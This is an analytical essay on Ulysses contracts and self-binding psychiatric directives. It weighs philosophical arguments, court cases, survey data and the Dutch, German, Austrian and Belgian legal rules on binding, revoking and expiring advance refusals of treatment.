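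*Can a Subject Consent to a ‘Ulysses Contract’?* (1982), by Morton Winston and three colleagues, discusses the case of J.S., a 24-year-old man with schizophrenia. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells it. J.S. took Prolixin, which relieved his psychosis but gave him uncontrollable movements of the legs, arms and tongue. He signed consent forms for an experimental programme that might reduce the movements. The programme began by taking him off all medication, and he became psychotic again and refused the experimental drug. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent didn't override this refusal, and the unit withdrew him. Once he was back on his old medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance.

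J.S.'s wishes changed and then changed back, like those of the man on social media. As Futility Closet tells the story, he had consented to the trial but had not asked researchers to ignore his later objections, so it is not clear that the unit let him down. He was also psychotic when he refused. If he lacked capacity, his case is closer to that of Dworkin's deranged Jehovah's Witness than to Ines's. A second chance would have brought the same difficulty, because he would have had to stop his medication again. Only a Ulysses contract could have helped him, and it would have authorised researchers to give an experimental drug to a psychotic man who was objecting to it.

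*Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) defends a more controversial kind of contract, which overrides the refusal of someone who is still competent. It borrows the example of Lucy from the bioethicist Ryan Spellecy. Lucy is a microbiology professor with paranoid schizophrenia who does well on medication. Occasionally she decides she has been well for so long that she no longer needs it. She grows distrustful, begins to hear voices, disappears, and lives on the streets until the police arrest her. Doctors stabilise her, she returns to work, and the cycle starts again. Standing and Lawlor call the stage between the first warning signs and the relapse "spiralling". Prompt treatment at that stage may prevent the relapse, but a spiralling patient can often still pass a capacity test and refuse treatment.

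### Reasons to hold Lucy to her contract

One defence of enforcing the contract appeals to Lucy's future after she refuses treatment. Autonomy includes being able to shape the circumstances in which one will live, as well as getting what one wants now, and Lucy will have to live with the consequences of a relapse. On this view, her doctors respect her autonomy by treating her because the contract is her means of arranging her own future, and the mere fact that she signed it before refusing is no reason to enforce it.

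This reasoning works for Lucy, who will spend most of that future wanting what the contract secures. It is less convincing for someone who is well for four months of the year and manic for eight, if manic wishes count for more because they last longer. And if Ines permanently changes her mind at 70, the same reasoning supports the enhancement, since she is the one who will live with the decision.

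Spellecy's own defence, as Standing and Lawlor explain it, draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. Unlike even a very strong desire, a plan has what Spellecy calls inertia, meaning that people who have made one don't reopen the question every time they feel differently. Someone has genuinely changed her mind about a plan only if she has rationally reconsidered it. Lucy stops taking her pills because she feels well, not because she has reconsidered her reasons for making the contract and found a fault in them. Her doctors can therefore enforce the plan without claiming to know better than she does how she should live.

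Standing and Lawlor think such an inquiry should be free of bias because it examines how the patient decided, not what she decided. Yet they also tell staff to look for desires that are significantly inconsistent with the patient's fundamental plans. Anyone who has changed her mind about something important will have such desires, so staff who count them against her are judging what she decided. Under Spellecy's test, Lucy must also meet a stricter standard than other patients, who may legally refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none. A defender can answer that Lucy asked for the stricter test herself.

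Standing and Lawlor add four arguments, meant to be taken together. First, they think competence comes in degrees, as skill on the guitar does. While spiralling, Lucy may still meet the usual minimum but be less competent than when she signed. Doctors could compare the two levels and follow the more competent decision. But this again lets the abler self decide, so a temporarily enhanced Ines could overrule her ordinary, healthy self.

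Their alternative is more promising. Doctors would keep a minimum standard but raise it when a patient had made a careful contract, as they might for an especially difficult or dangerous decision. Bielby, in *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment*, considers a varying standard problematic in England, where one statutory test applies and competent people are allowed to make unwise decisions. Someone would also have to decide how high to set the standard. If Ines could decide this herself, she might set a standard at 30 that no one could meet at 70.

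They next argue that when two competent decisions conflict, doctors should ask which fits better with what the person finds meaningful. They take this from the surgeon Atul Gawande, who argues that doctors often overlook dying people's deepest concerns while trying to prolong their lives. If Lucy cares most about her work and the people close to her, the contract protects both. The argument depends on her caring about the same things when she makes each decision, which is plausible for someone who goes back to her job after every episode.

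*Binding the Self* (2023) similarly argues that a person has the authority to make a Ulysses contract only to the extent that her earlier will is the better expression of values she still holds when the contract takes effect. This explains how a contract could bind Lucy even though a wish has no special authority just because it is old. It also means that a contract stops binding someone whose values have really changed.

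Standing and Lawlor's third argument is that the restriction on Lucy would be temporary. They compare her to a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A stranger may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. Similarly, doctors would treat Lucy until she was stable and discuss the contract with her, and she could then cancel it. In their version of the myth, the crew tell Ulysses that he can sail back to the Sirens once he is out of earshot, if he still wants to.

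Standing and Lawlor add that Ulysses might pass a test of competence while tied to the mast. He could explain that everyone else who tried to reach the Sirens had died on the rocks, that he might be the first to succeed, and that he could not think of a better death. Anyone who thinks we must always obey a competent person, which Standing and Lawlor consider the extreme position, would have to untie him.

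The man on the bridge may lack a fact, however, whereas Lucy may know everything her doctors know about her illness. They would be holding her because they suspected that something was wrong with her judgment. In the myth, the song is magical, so there is no doubt that it has affected Ulysses' judgment, but a psychiatrist has to distinguish a patient who is relapsing from one who is tired of the side effects. Still, few people would untie Ulysses, which counts against the view that competence always settles the matter.

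The fourth argument addresses doctors who feel that forcing treatment on someone is worse than failing to help her. Standing and Lawlor agree that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it, but think there are exceptions. For example, a father who leaves his two-week-old daughter to starve acts as badly as one who smothers her. Lucy is vulnerable, her doctors have a duty of care, and she wrote the contract for this situation, so ignoring it could amount to neglect.

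They admit that this argument alone would show only that both options were equally bad. It may not show even that, because Lucy is refusing treatment, whereas the baby has not refused to be fed. A competent refusal normally ends a doctor's duty to treat, so calling the omission neglect assumes that the contract outranks the refusal.

### Has she really changed her mind?

These arguments make a reasonable case for contracts like Lucy's if staff can recognise a genuine change of mind. Critics doubt that staff can, and Standing and Lawlor cite Dresser's 1982 legal analysis, *Ulysses and the Psychiatrists*, in connection with this worry. Standing and Lawlor reply by imagining two ways a patient called Jack might withdraw from his contract. He might make an appointment and explain that he no longer wants it. Or the police might arrest him, a friend might report that he has stopped taking his medication,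 and Jack might insist to the psychiatrist that he is fine.

Those two situations are easy to tell apart, but many genuine changes of mind would look like neither. In the research on how well people remember their treatment wishes, many older people had changed their minds without noticing. Someone like that would have no reason to make an appointment, and might discover that she disagreed with her contract only when a doctor tried to carry it out.

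Bielby reports another difficulty from the philosopher Jennifer Radden's work on revoking decisions over one's own future. Some patients with episodic illness "shift and vacillate", so that they are competent in some senses of the word but not in others. Staff keen to enforce a contract could pick whichever sense suited them. Respecting a change of mind also doesn't always mean leaving someone alone. In one of Radden's examples, a patient stays longer in hospital because staff follow her changed wishes.

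Standing and Lawlor would reduce the risk of error by imposing strict conditions. Patients could make a contract only while well, only if they had relapsed before, and only for a treatment that they had tried and found effective. They would have to explain their reasons and set a time limit, and a medical-legal body would have to approve the contract. Standing and Lawlor would also let patients state how much restraint they would accept, adapting a suggestion Dresser made about advance directives. If enforcing the contract required more restraint than that, staff would have to stop trying to enforce it.

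These conditions would have excluded J.S., because he could not have found the experimental drug effective before trying it. They would also exclude Ines, because at 30 she has never accepted an enhancement and regretted it, whereas Lucy knows from experience what she is protecting herself against.

Taking away an option that Lucy's later self would have chosen seems to reduce that self's autonomy, even if we can reliably judge her state of mind. Pettigrew calls this the binding problem. One could say that both a self at a given time and a person over a whole lifetime can be autonomous, and that binding serves the lifetime kind of autonomy. Pettigrew replies that we would still need to know which kind should come first when they conflict. He adds that a self might last for years, until the person's preferences change again, and he leaves the problem open.

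Deciding in favour of the whole person wouldn't clearly favour Ines's earlier self. Lucy's life as a whole looks self-governed because she will endorse most of the course she has set. But if Ines decides at 30, changes her mind at 60 and lives to 90, she will have spent thirty years on each side of the question, and an appeal to her whole life doesn't explain why the first thirty should prevail.

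Bielby rejects talk of separate selves and holds that there is only one person at different times. On this view, a patient who signs a Ulysses contract waives her own right to choose freely in a particular situation, rather than acquiring a right against somebody else in the future. This description is tidier, but if there is only one Lucy, the woman who gave up the right is the woman who now wants it back, and it isn't obvious why she can't have it.

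### Promises to oneself

Suppose that Ines promised herself at 30 never to accept enhancement. The person who receives a promise can normally cancel it. Since Ines received this one, she can apparently cancel it as soon as it becomes inconvenient, and it is hard to see how it ever bound her. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, traces the modern form of this puzzle to the philosopher Marcus Singer, who in 1959 put forward three plausible claims:

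1. If you have a duty to someone, that person has a right against you.
2. Anyone with a right can give it up, and so release the other person from the duty.
3. You can't release yourself from a duty.

Together they imply that nobody has duties to herself. Thomas Hobbes argued similarly in 1651 that a sovereign who can repeal the laws whenever he likes is not subject to them.

Muñoz rejects the third claim. A sovereign who can repeal a law is still bound by it until he does so, and Ines could likewise be bound by her promise until she releases herself. This makes sense of promises to oneself, but it won't reassure someone who wanted a commitment she couldn't undo. Schaab's *Binding Oneself* discusses Paul Schofield's comparison of a person who can release herself from her own promise to a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs.

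Schaab replies that it may be hard for people to release themselves from a promise to themselves. On an account by Yuliya Kanygina, which he discusses with sympathy, they can do so only through a decision that they endorse on reflection. A medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado has not released himself from his duty not to harm himself, but a leading scientist who does the same after careful thought has. If this is right, Ines at 70 could not release herself on impulse, but she could if she had thought the matter through.

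At 30, Ines might prefer a promise that she can't cancel at 70. Schofield holds that we can have duties to ourselves at other times, which we can't waive now because we don't now occupy our point of view from those times. If such duties run to past selves, Ines at 70 would need permission from her 30-year-old self, who can no longer give it, much as the wife of Parfit's Russian needed permission from her husband's younger self.

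Muñoz objects that duties of this kind would rule out sensible trade-offs. A person could not agree to have her wisdom teeth out, because she can't yet consent from the point of view of the groggy patient she will become. Duties to past selves seem even harder to accept. A woman who vowed at nine never to marry would need permission to marry from her nine-year-old self, who no longer exists.

Ines could also give the power of release to someone else. Muñoz mentions Daniel Kading's suggestion that someone who receives a promise might transfer the right to cancel it. Ines's doctor could promise to refuse her unless her brother agreed. Bielby proposes a milder arrangement for psychiatric patients, in which a trusted person shares legal capacity with the patient and helps her make and carry out the contract.

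Ines would benefit from having someone to talk to who remembered why she signed. But giving her brother a veto would only move the decision to him. If she thought about it for a year, was sure, and he still said no, he would control what happened to her mind because of a wish she no longer held.

### Four frozen embryos

Under contract law, changing your mind usually doesn't release you from an agreement. People who agree to sell a house and then regret it must normally go through with the sale or pay damages. *Binding Future Selves* (Matsumura, 2014) examines an exception that some American courts have made for agreements about parenthood and similar matters.

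In *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, a married couple turned to in vitro fertilisation after the wife lost both fallopian tubes to two ectopic pregnancies, in which the embryo grows outside the womb. The clinic's consent form had a section on what should happen to any spare embryos. In her husband's presence, the wife wrote that if they separated, the embryos should return to her for implantation, and both signed. For later attempts, he signed blank forms and she then filled in the same words. She eventually had twins. When the couple divorced several years later, she wanted to use the four remaining frozen embryos, and he objected.

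The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2000) sided with the husband. The judges concluded that the form didn't clearly represent what the couple intended if they divorced. They also said they would not enforce even an unambiguous agreement if it would make someone a parent against their will. *Reproductive Health* (2000) notes that two other courts of last resort had supported enforcement in related cases. A year later, New Jersey's highest court took a position closer to that of Massachusetts. According to Arizona State University's *J. B. v. M. B. (2001)*, it decided to enforce such agreements unless one party changed their mind before the embryos were used or destroyed.

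Matsumura thinks these courts treat the person who made the agreement and the person who now objects to it as if they were different selves, and protect the later one without explaining why. The husband's promise that his wife could use the embryos and his later objection were both decisions about reproduction. If such decisions are central to a person's life, that is as much a reason to uphold the promise as the objection. The wife had also relied on the promise in making her own plans.

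This is a good criticism of the idea of different selves, but the ruling may not depend on that idea. Making a man a father against his will is serious even if he is the same person who signed the form, so judges can refuse to do it without a theory of identity.

Anthony Kronman's account, which Matsumura also discusses, is closer to Ines's situation. Kronman distinguished disappointment, when a bargain turns out worse than expected, from regret, when someone's goals have changed so much that the bargain no longer makes sense to her. His example of such a change was a religious conversion. He thought that forcing such a person to carry out a personal services contract would be a form of self-enslavement, although she might still have to pay damages.

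A court might have compensated the wife in Massachusetts for what she had lost. But people may not have relied on Ines's refusal in this way. If Ines withdraws it at 70, there may be no one to compensate, and the usual reason for holding people to their agreements would then be missing.

### What was Ines afraid of?

Ines might have written "refuse me even if I ask" because she feared a moment of weakness. At 70, a few weeks after her husband's funeral, she might beg for a drug that she has always thought wrong, and be appalled by the request a month later. The man who stays on social media for thirty minutes faces a similar temptation, but he gets his old preferences back when he logs off. Enhancement might change Ines's values permanently, and she could then spend the rest of her life approving of a wish that would otherwise have passed within a month.

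To judge whether the wish is a passing one, her doctors therefore need to know whether she would still want the enhancement after some time without it, not whether she would be glad of it afterwards. This is a good reason for Ines to ask them at 30 to make her wait, especially if the procedure is irreversible. She would lose some time but still make the decision herself, and nobody would have to restrain her, because the doctors would only have to withhold the procedure. Bielby suggests that English law could distinguish between making an instruction irrevocable and limiting a future choice while leaving revocation possible. A delay would do the latter.

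Ines might instead have feared that she would sincerely change her mind. By 70 she may have read a great deal, watched her friends accept enhancement, and concluded that her younger self was wrong. The case for Lucy's contract doesn't extend to this. Lucy stops her medication without reconsidering her plan, and she still cares about the things the contract protects. Ines has reconsidered her plan and may no longer care about what it was meant to protect. Lucy's doctors also give her back her freedom once she is stable, but Ines might hold her new opinion for the rest of her life, and doctors who waited for it to change might never give her freedom back.

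At 30, Ines could reply that gradual change is the danger. People do come to accept things that would once have horrified them, through steps that each seem reasonable at the time. But she can't tell in advance whether a change would corrupt her or teach her something, because either way she would end up believing what she now thinks is false. Forbidding every such change would also prevent her from correcting a mistake.

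She can still try to persuade her future self. She could write down why she objects to enhancement and ask that someone read her reasons to her before any procedure. At 70 she might find them convincing again. If she understands them, has had time to think and still wants the enhancement, her written refusal from age 30 is not a reason for her doctors to withhold it, though they may have reasons of their own.

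## What has experience with self-binding shown?

The argument for enforcing Lucy's contract depends on her knowing from experience what she is protecting herself against. Some patients with this knowledge have asked for such a contract. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe P, a 48-year-old former electrician who had been hospitalized about twenty times. During one manic episode he lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. His family could usually tell when an episode was starting, but P would then refuse treatment and seem in control of himself, so he typically did not meet the legal threshold for compulsory treatment until he was much worse.

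For three years, whenever he was well, P asked for compulsory treatment at the first signs of an episode, although he hated being detained. English law gave him no way to make this request binding. The signs he listed included fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. He drew the list from long experience that no doctor could match, but people also travel and take up philosophy when they are well. Anyone enforcing P's wishes would have had to recognise the pattern rather than react to a single sign.

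Gergel and Owen report that, in one study, 97 per cent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. Capacity often returns in about a month. So at the height of an episode, there is usually little doubt about which P should decide. But P wanted doctors to act before he was ill enough to be admitted, and a study of people already in hospital can't show how many have lost capacity at that earlier stage.

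### What people with bipolar disorder think

Few researchers had asked patients about self-binding before *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021), which analysed a survey from late 2017. The charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 1,131 completed it or a parallel version for carers, a response rate of 5.6 per cent. The researchers kept the answers of 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder.

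One question described a statement in which a person asks others to respect their care plan "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932, 77 per cent thought this was definitely or probably a good idea, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent were against it. The researchers then asked people to explain their view in their own words. Of the 565 explanations left after they set aside 56 unclear replies, 463 (82 per cent) supported the idea, 37 (7 per cent) were ambivalent and 65 (12 per cent) rejected it. Support looks higher in this group mainly because few of the neutral people wrote anything.

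The main reason people gave for supporting the idea was that illness distorts their thinking. The table shows how often people gave each kind of reason, and many gave more than one.

| Reason or concern | Supporters (463) | Ambivalent (37) | Opponents (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking is distorted during illness | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking during illness can be valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as lower risk of suicide | 13% | 5% | 2% |
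| Greater control or autonomy | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Loss of rights or respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Problems in writing or applying the directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Some supporters said they became a different person when ill. Dresser had used a similar idea about dementia to argue that a directive might have no authority over the later patient. These respondents concluded the opposite, that nobody should listen to the person they became. They probably didn't mean that they literally became someone else. Gergel and colleagues suggest that some of the harsher language was deliberate exaggeration, which people used to distance themselves from how they behaved when ill.

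One opponent said that mania made them happy and productive and moved their life forward in ways a hospital stay could not. Their most destructive behaviour came during depression, but they expected a psychiatrist to press them to agree to treatment for both mania and depression. This person might have accepted a directive that covered depression alone. Another feared making a permanent commitment because their family was very controlling. A few opponents did not oppose compulsory treatment but objected that a directive might stop doctors from using their own judgment in a crisis.

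The 82 per cent can't be generalised to everyone with bipolar disorder, because those who answered had joined a charity's mailing list and were probably more interested in planning ahead than most patients. They were mostly white British, female and well educated, and nobody checked their diagnoses. The researchers also began the question by telling them that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. This was meant to encourage critical thinking, but it may have encouraged agreement too.

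People may also approve of self-binding without wanting it for themselves. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that 69 per cent of respondents in the same survey supported having a self-binding clause in their own directive. Of those who explained their view, 62 per cent had gone into hospital at least once, but only 36 per cent of the supporters reported ever being detained. Most supporters therefore knew the illness well but had not experienced the force they were endorsing. Among opponents, 25 per cent reported having been detained, so there is no sign that detention had turned people against the idea.

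Gergel and colleagues also think most respondents assumed that staff would enforce a directive only once the patient could no longer make the decision, and that this change would be obvious. If so, the survey gives little support to a contract like Lucy's, which staff could enforce while she still passed a capacity test. Only 12 people raised doubts about whether capacity would definitely be impaired when staff acted, which the researchers take as a sign of confidence. This is weak evidence, because people asked why they called something a good idea will not usually list what might go wrong.

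The survey does count against the objection of the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which has called for an end to involuntary treatment and the assessment of mental capacity because it believes they discriminate against disabled people. Hundreds of the people the Committee wants to protect said they would want others to overrule them. These respondents can't give up anybody else's rights, but a self-binding directive binds only the person who makes it, so those who reject the idea could decline to sign one. They would need protection mainly against relatives or doctors who pressed them to sign.

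### A law that few people use

The Netherlands has given self-binding directives legal force since 2008 and revised the rules in 2020. The requirements are strict, as Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) explain in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. Someone has to confirm the patient's capacity when she makes the directive. The directive must say when compulsory treatment should begin, what the treatment should be, how long it may last, how long the directive remains valid and whom to contact. Before anyone can enforce it, a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorise the treatment.

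Under the Dutch rules, a patient who wants to cancel or change her directive must meet the same conditions as when she made it. If Jack told a psychiatrist during a relapse that he no longer wanted his contract, that would not be enough to cancel it. But a healthy person who has changed her mind must also go through a formal procedure to withdraw, whereas in England she could withdraw an advance refusal of treatment without writing anything down.

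Very few patients in the Netherlands receive compulsory care on the basis of a self-binding directive. The health ministry's monitoring report, *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023* (Ministerie van VWS, 2024), found that authorisations based on these directives rose from an average of two a month to three. Judges granted 15,655 authorisations for compulsory care in total in 2023, so self-binding directives accounted for roughly one in 400.

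These figures leave out any directive that works without going to court. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed a policy expert who said that for some patients having a directive was enough, because it gave them the peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. Relatives can also remind a patient of what she wrote and persuade her to accept help. But van Melle and colleagues report that few people complete directives. Many professionals have never heard of them, and one patient was shocked to learn how long the option had existed without anybody mentioning it.

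The court procedure is another obstacle because it can take more than four weeks (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*), while a patient can go from the first symptoms to a crisis in days. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a patient who everyone, including the court, agreed needed treatment at once. The practitioner expected authorisation within three days but did not get it. By the time a judge approves early treatment, the patient may well be ill enough for doctors to use their ordinary emergency powers, in which case the directive will have achieved nothing.

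Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had a directive, thirteen professionals and the policy expert. Several described benefits that P had hoped for. One patient said that staff could now admit her without waiting for her to become a danger to anyone, which she never did. A psychologist recalled a woman who had asked for medication as soon as possible, because waiting could double her hospital stay.

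Others described failures. One woman had also asked for immediate medication, but the team that knew about her directive did not bring it to the ward until a week after her admission. Another patient's sister called to say that the patient was becoming ill. Staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and found nothing wrong, but the sister turned out to be right. A man had asked for biperiden instead of antipsychotics. Biperiden is usually given to reduce the side effects of antipsychotics and doesn't treat psychosis, so his doctors probably could not follow his instructions without breaking professional standards. He no longer expected psychiatrists to do what he had written.

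None of the interviews compares patients who had directives with similar patients who did not. Scholten and colleagues cite research finding that ordinary psychiatric directives, which record a patient's preferences without binding her, significantly reduce involuntary admissions. But the number of involuntary admissions would be a poor measure of P's plan, since he wanted to be admitted involuntarily, only sooner. A fair test would measure how much money, work and friendship patients lost in each episode, and what they thought of their treatment once they had recovered.

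Hardly anyone in the Dutch interviews raised the deeper objections found in the philosophical literature, such as that a directive can't allow for a change of mind. Van Melle and colleagues suggest that these objections don't apply in practice. The interviews can't support that, because they included only patients who had chosen to have a directive and professionals who worked with such patients. Three of the seven patients also worked for mental health institutions, and Van Melle and colleagues warn that their participants were likely to favour directives. People who had wanted to cancel a directive and found it hard, or who had refused to sign one, would have been better able to say whether the objections apply.

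A Dutch government letter on the official documents site Officiële Bekendmakingen quotes the first evaluation of the 2020 act and a companion law on compulsory care, which found that the laws had largely failed to be accessible, workable and easy to introduce. A bill to amend both laws aims to reduce coercion and give patients more control over their care, according to its explanatory memorandum on the consultation site Internetconsultatie.nl. The detailed notes on the same site propose adding a definition of the self-binding directive to the act. This might make directives better known, but it would not speed up the courts.

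### German refusals and the proposed safeguards

German law is almost the reverse of Dutch law. A person can refuse psychiatric treatment in advance, and doctors must respect the refusal even if they have detained her and think the treatment would help. But she can't instruct them to treat her against her will under conditions she has set.

Cancelling a German directive requires no formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense because a binding refusal of treatment can expose a person to great harm, while letting her change her mind and accept treatment carries relatively little risk. Like a German directive, Ines's refusal of enhancement rules something out in advance, and the German rule would let her withdraw it easily if she changed her mind at 70. But that reasoning applies only if the treatment is fairly safe and in her medical interest. A procedure that permanently altered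 a healthy woman's values might be riskier than leaving her alone, which is a further reason to make her wait.

A team led from Ruhr University Bochum has studied whether Germany should also allow self-binding. For *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 patients, relatives and professionals, and held a group discussion with five experts on ethics and law. Scholten and colleagues then compared the German findings with those from the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. In all three countries, people hoped for more control over treatment, earlier help and better relations with doctors. They worried that relatives or doctors might influence what a patient wrote, that staff might not find the directive in a crisis, and that it might be hard to tell whether the patient had lost capacity.

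Participants in all three countries also worried that a directive might be out of date. Yet Scholten and colleagues report that the participants had few or no worries about "outdated consent", one of the main objections in the ethical literature. The two worries are closely related, because if a directive no longer reflects what the patient wants when she is well, treating her by force under it means relying on consent she no longer gives. The participants seem to have seen this as a problem of keeping documents up to date, which is reasonable for patients who recover between episodes and can revise what they wrote. One Dutch patient said she had learned more each time she fell ill and had added it to her directive.

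Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages* (2023) concludes that the benefits of self-binding clearly outweigh the risks. It recommends having a neutral person present when the patient writes her directive and using a secure digital system to make it available in a crisis. After any compulsory treatment, the patient, a relative and the doctor should meet to discuss whether it followed her wishes, and she should be able to change the directive. Van Melle and colleagues also describe a quicker procedure, in which a trusted person and the psychiatrist would apply together and a judge would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

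These are sensible precautions, though the claim about benefits and risks rests on published arguments and interviews rather than on a count of patients whom directives helped or harmed. The review after treatment is probably the most valuable precaution, because it gives the patient regular chances to say that the whole arrangement was a mistake, while nobody doubts her capacity.

### Is wanting to be bound a sign of self-knowledge?

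P's request is persuasive partly because his history supports it. A healthy person who asks others to bind her may have no comparable history, and her eagerness to sign is weak evidence that she has judged herself correctly. A smoker might hand a friend £200 and agree to lose it if he is still smoking in six months. The contract helps him if he knows that he tends to give in and that the thought of losing the money will stop him. If he overestimates his willpower, he will go on smoking and lose the £200 as well. He would sign in either case, and might be more enthusiastic when he is overconfident.

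The smoker might also sign because a friend recommended it, because he wanted to look determined, or because he had not understood that he could lose the money. The signature alone would not show why he had signed. It would help to observe him over several attempts to quit, and to ask him beforehand how likely he thought he was to fail, then compare his answer with the result.

The same doubt applies to Ines's words "refuse me even if I ask". She would be more likely to write them if she were very sure of her refusal at 30, but that certainty wouldn't improve her chances of being right about herself at 70.

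### From mania to enhancement

P has lived through his later state many times, so he knows how it harms him and can check his predictions against what happens. Each time he recovers, he again holds the view that led him to ask for early treatment. Ines has none of these advantages when she first refuses enhancement, and if she later changes her mind, she may never return to her earlier view.

The Dutch patients' practical difficulties are more relevant to Ines. Somebody has to know that her refusal exists, and Mrs W's children did not know about their mother's. Ines should also say precisely what she is refusing, because doctors had trouble deciding whether a patient was merely excited or had crossed the line described in her directive. A refusal of "any alteration of my mind" would be far harder to apply.

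Delay ruins a self-binding directive because staff have to act quickly, for instance by admitting a patient to hospital, but Ines's doctors can enforce her refusal by doing nothing. That makes her refusal much easier to carry out, including when it's wrong to do so. A Dutch psychiatrist who wants to treat a patient against her will has to persuade a judge, but a doctor who turned Ines away at 70 because of what she wrote at 30 might never have to explain himself to anyone unless she had the energy to complain.

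Ines could acquire something like P's experience if the enhancement were temporary. Suppose she takes a drug that sharpens her mind for three months. While it works, she neglects her friends and insists on another dose. When it wears off, she is horrified. After this has happened three times, she asks her doctor to refuse her the next time she demands more. She now knows what the enhanced state is like, and she has returned to her earlier view each time. Her request deserves much more attention than one she made at 30 about a drug she had never tried.

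Even so, her experience would not settle whose wish should count. Her doctors could accurately predict what she would ask for, but if she were competent both on and off the drug, as she was with the implant, they would still need a reason to refuse her.

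## Should a refusal expire or need renewal?

While Ines is competent, the age of her refusal hardly matters, because she can withdraw it whenever she likes. It matters if she develops dementia at 80 and her doctors have only a page that she signed at 30. Lawmakers could have set an expiry date for the refusal or required her to renew it from time to time. Either rule would spare some people from an instruction they no longer agreed with, but it would also take protection away from people who still wanted it and missed a deadline.

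### Five designs

The main designs differ most in what they make of silence and of lost capacity.

| Design | If the person says nothing | If she has lost capacity |
|---|---|---|
| In force until revoked | The refusal continues | It continues for the rest of her life |
| Fixed term | It ends on a set date | It ends on that date, unless the rules stop the clock |
| Periodic confirmation | Someone asks her, and a default rule decides what no answer means | She can't answer, so the default rule decides |
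| Lapse by conduct | It continues, unless she has acted against it | It continues, unless she acted against it earlier or, on some readings, does so now |
| Delayed revocation | It continues | It continues, unless she had already given notice and the rules let the notice run |

Under English law, a refusal stays in force until the person revokes it or does something inconsistent with it. If refusals expired after a fixed term, she would have to remember to renew hers before the deadline, whereas periodic confirmation would make someone else responsible for asking whether she still refuses.

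### Austria's eight years

In Austria, a binding refusal of treatment stops being binding after eight years, or sooner if the patient chose a shorter period, according to the statute reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 7 PatVG Erneuerung*. The patient can renew it after a doctor has again explained what it involves, and the eight years then start again. Changing any part of the directive also restarts the period for the whole directive. An earlier version of the statute, reprinted by the bioethics institute IMABE, set the term at five years. The longer term also covers directives that already existed when the amendment took effect, according to JUSLINE's *§ 18a PatVG Übergangsbestimmung*.

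A directive does not lose its binding force while the patient lacks the capacity to renew it. If a woman develops dementia in the seventh year, her refusal binds her doctors for as long as she is ill, even if that is twenty years, but if she forgets to renew it and falls ill in the ninth year, it doesn't bind them at all. This fits the purpose of the deadline, which is to make a competent person think again, although the contrast looks arbitrary. Once she can't think again, expiry would only remove an instruction she could no longer replace. Dworkin could accept this rule, since he holds that a decision stands unless its maker changed her mind while competent.

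Doctors could presumably still treat an expired refusal as evidence of what the patient wanted, because the statute has a separate category for directives that deserve consideration but are not binding.

An eight-year term would have changed the case of Mrs W, the Jehovah's Witness who wavered over a transfusion. She signed her refusal in 2001 and never renewed it, so it would have stopped being binding in 2009. Poole presumed that she still had capacity in 2020, and on that presumption her dementia came too late to keep the term from running out. Her doctors could have gone straight to the question of her best interests. But if she had believed in the refusal all along, she would have lost its protection by missing a deadline.

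The value of renewal also depends on the conversation that goes with it. On Land Salzburg's official renewal form, *Erneuerung einer Patientenverfügung*, the patient identifies her earlier directive by its date and declares that, after careful thought and a medical explanation, she upholds it unchanged. Unless somebody first read her the directive, a patient who had changed her mind without noticing, like many people in Ditto and Loftus's study, could sincerely renew a refusal she no longer agreed with.

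Austria also set a deadline that was too demanding. Its law on assisted suicide made a person's directive valid for only one year, and the Constitutional Court struck that limit down in December 2024. Österreichisches Parlament's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to a government bill, report that the court objected less to the limit itself than to making a seriously ill person repeat every step of the original procedure. Under the bill, the directive would be extended for another year if one doctor confirmed that the person still had capacity, still had the qualifying illness and had freely kept to the decision. Five years after the original directive, the person would need a new one, with fresh explanations from two doctors, because treatment would probably have changed by then.

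These directives let someone obtain a lethal drug, so an outdated one is dangerous in a way that an outdated refusal of enhancement is not. But the bill treats whether the person's wish has changed and whether medicine has changed as separate questions, while an Austrian refusal of treatment combines them in one renewal. Ines could confirm her wish in a few minutes, but explaining what enhancement could now do would take much longer. That explanation would be most useful when a new procedure appeared, whether or not eight years had passed.

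### Why Belgium dropped its time limit

Belgium instead abolished expiry for advance declarations in which people ask for euthanasia in case they can no longer express their wishes. Under the 2002 act, a declaration counted only if the person had made or confirmed it less than five years before losing that ability. The Chambre des représentants' *Projet de loi visant à modifier la législation relative à l'euthanasie* describes this requirement as a needless administrative burden, since anyone could withdraw or amend a declaration at will. The chamber passed the bill by 95 votes to 3, with 37 abstentions. Declarations from before 2 April 2020 kept their five-year term, whereas Austria had extended its longer term to existing directives.

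The year before, Belgian lawmakers had chosen a compromise. A document from the Chambre des représentants describes a 2019 law under which unregistered declarations would last ten years. Registered ones would last indefinitely, with a reminder every ten years, and would stay valid even if the person did not reply. The 2020 act replaced this arrangement with unlimited validity for all new declarations.

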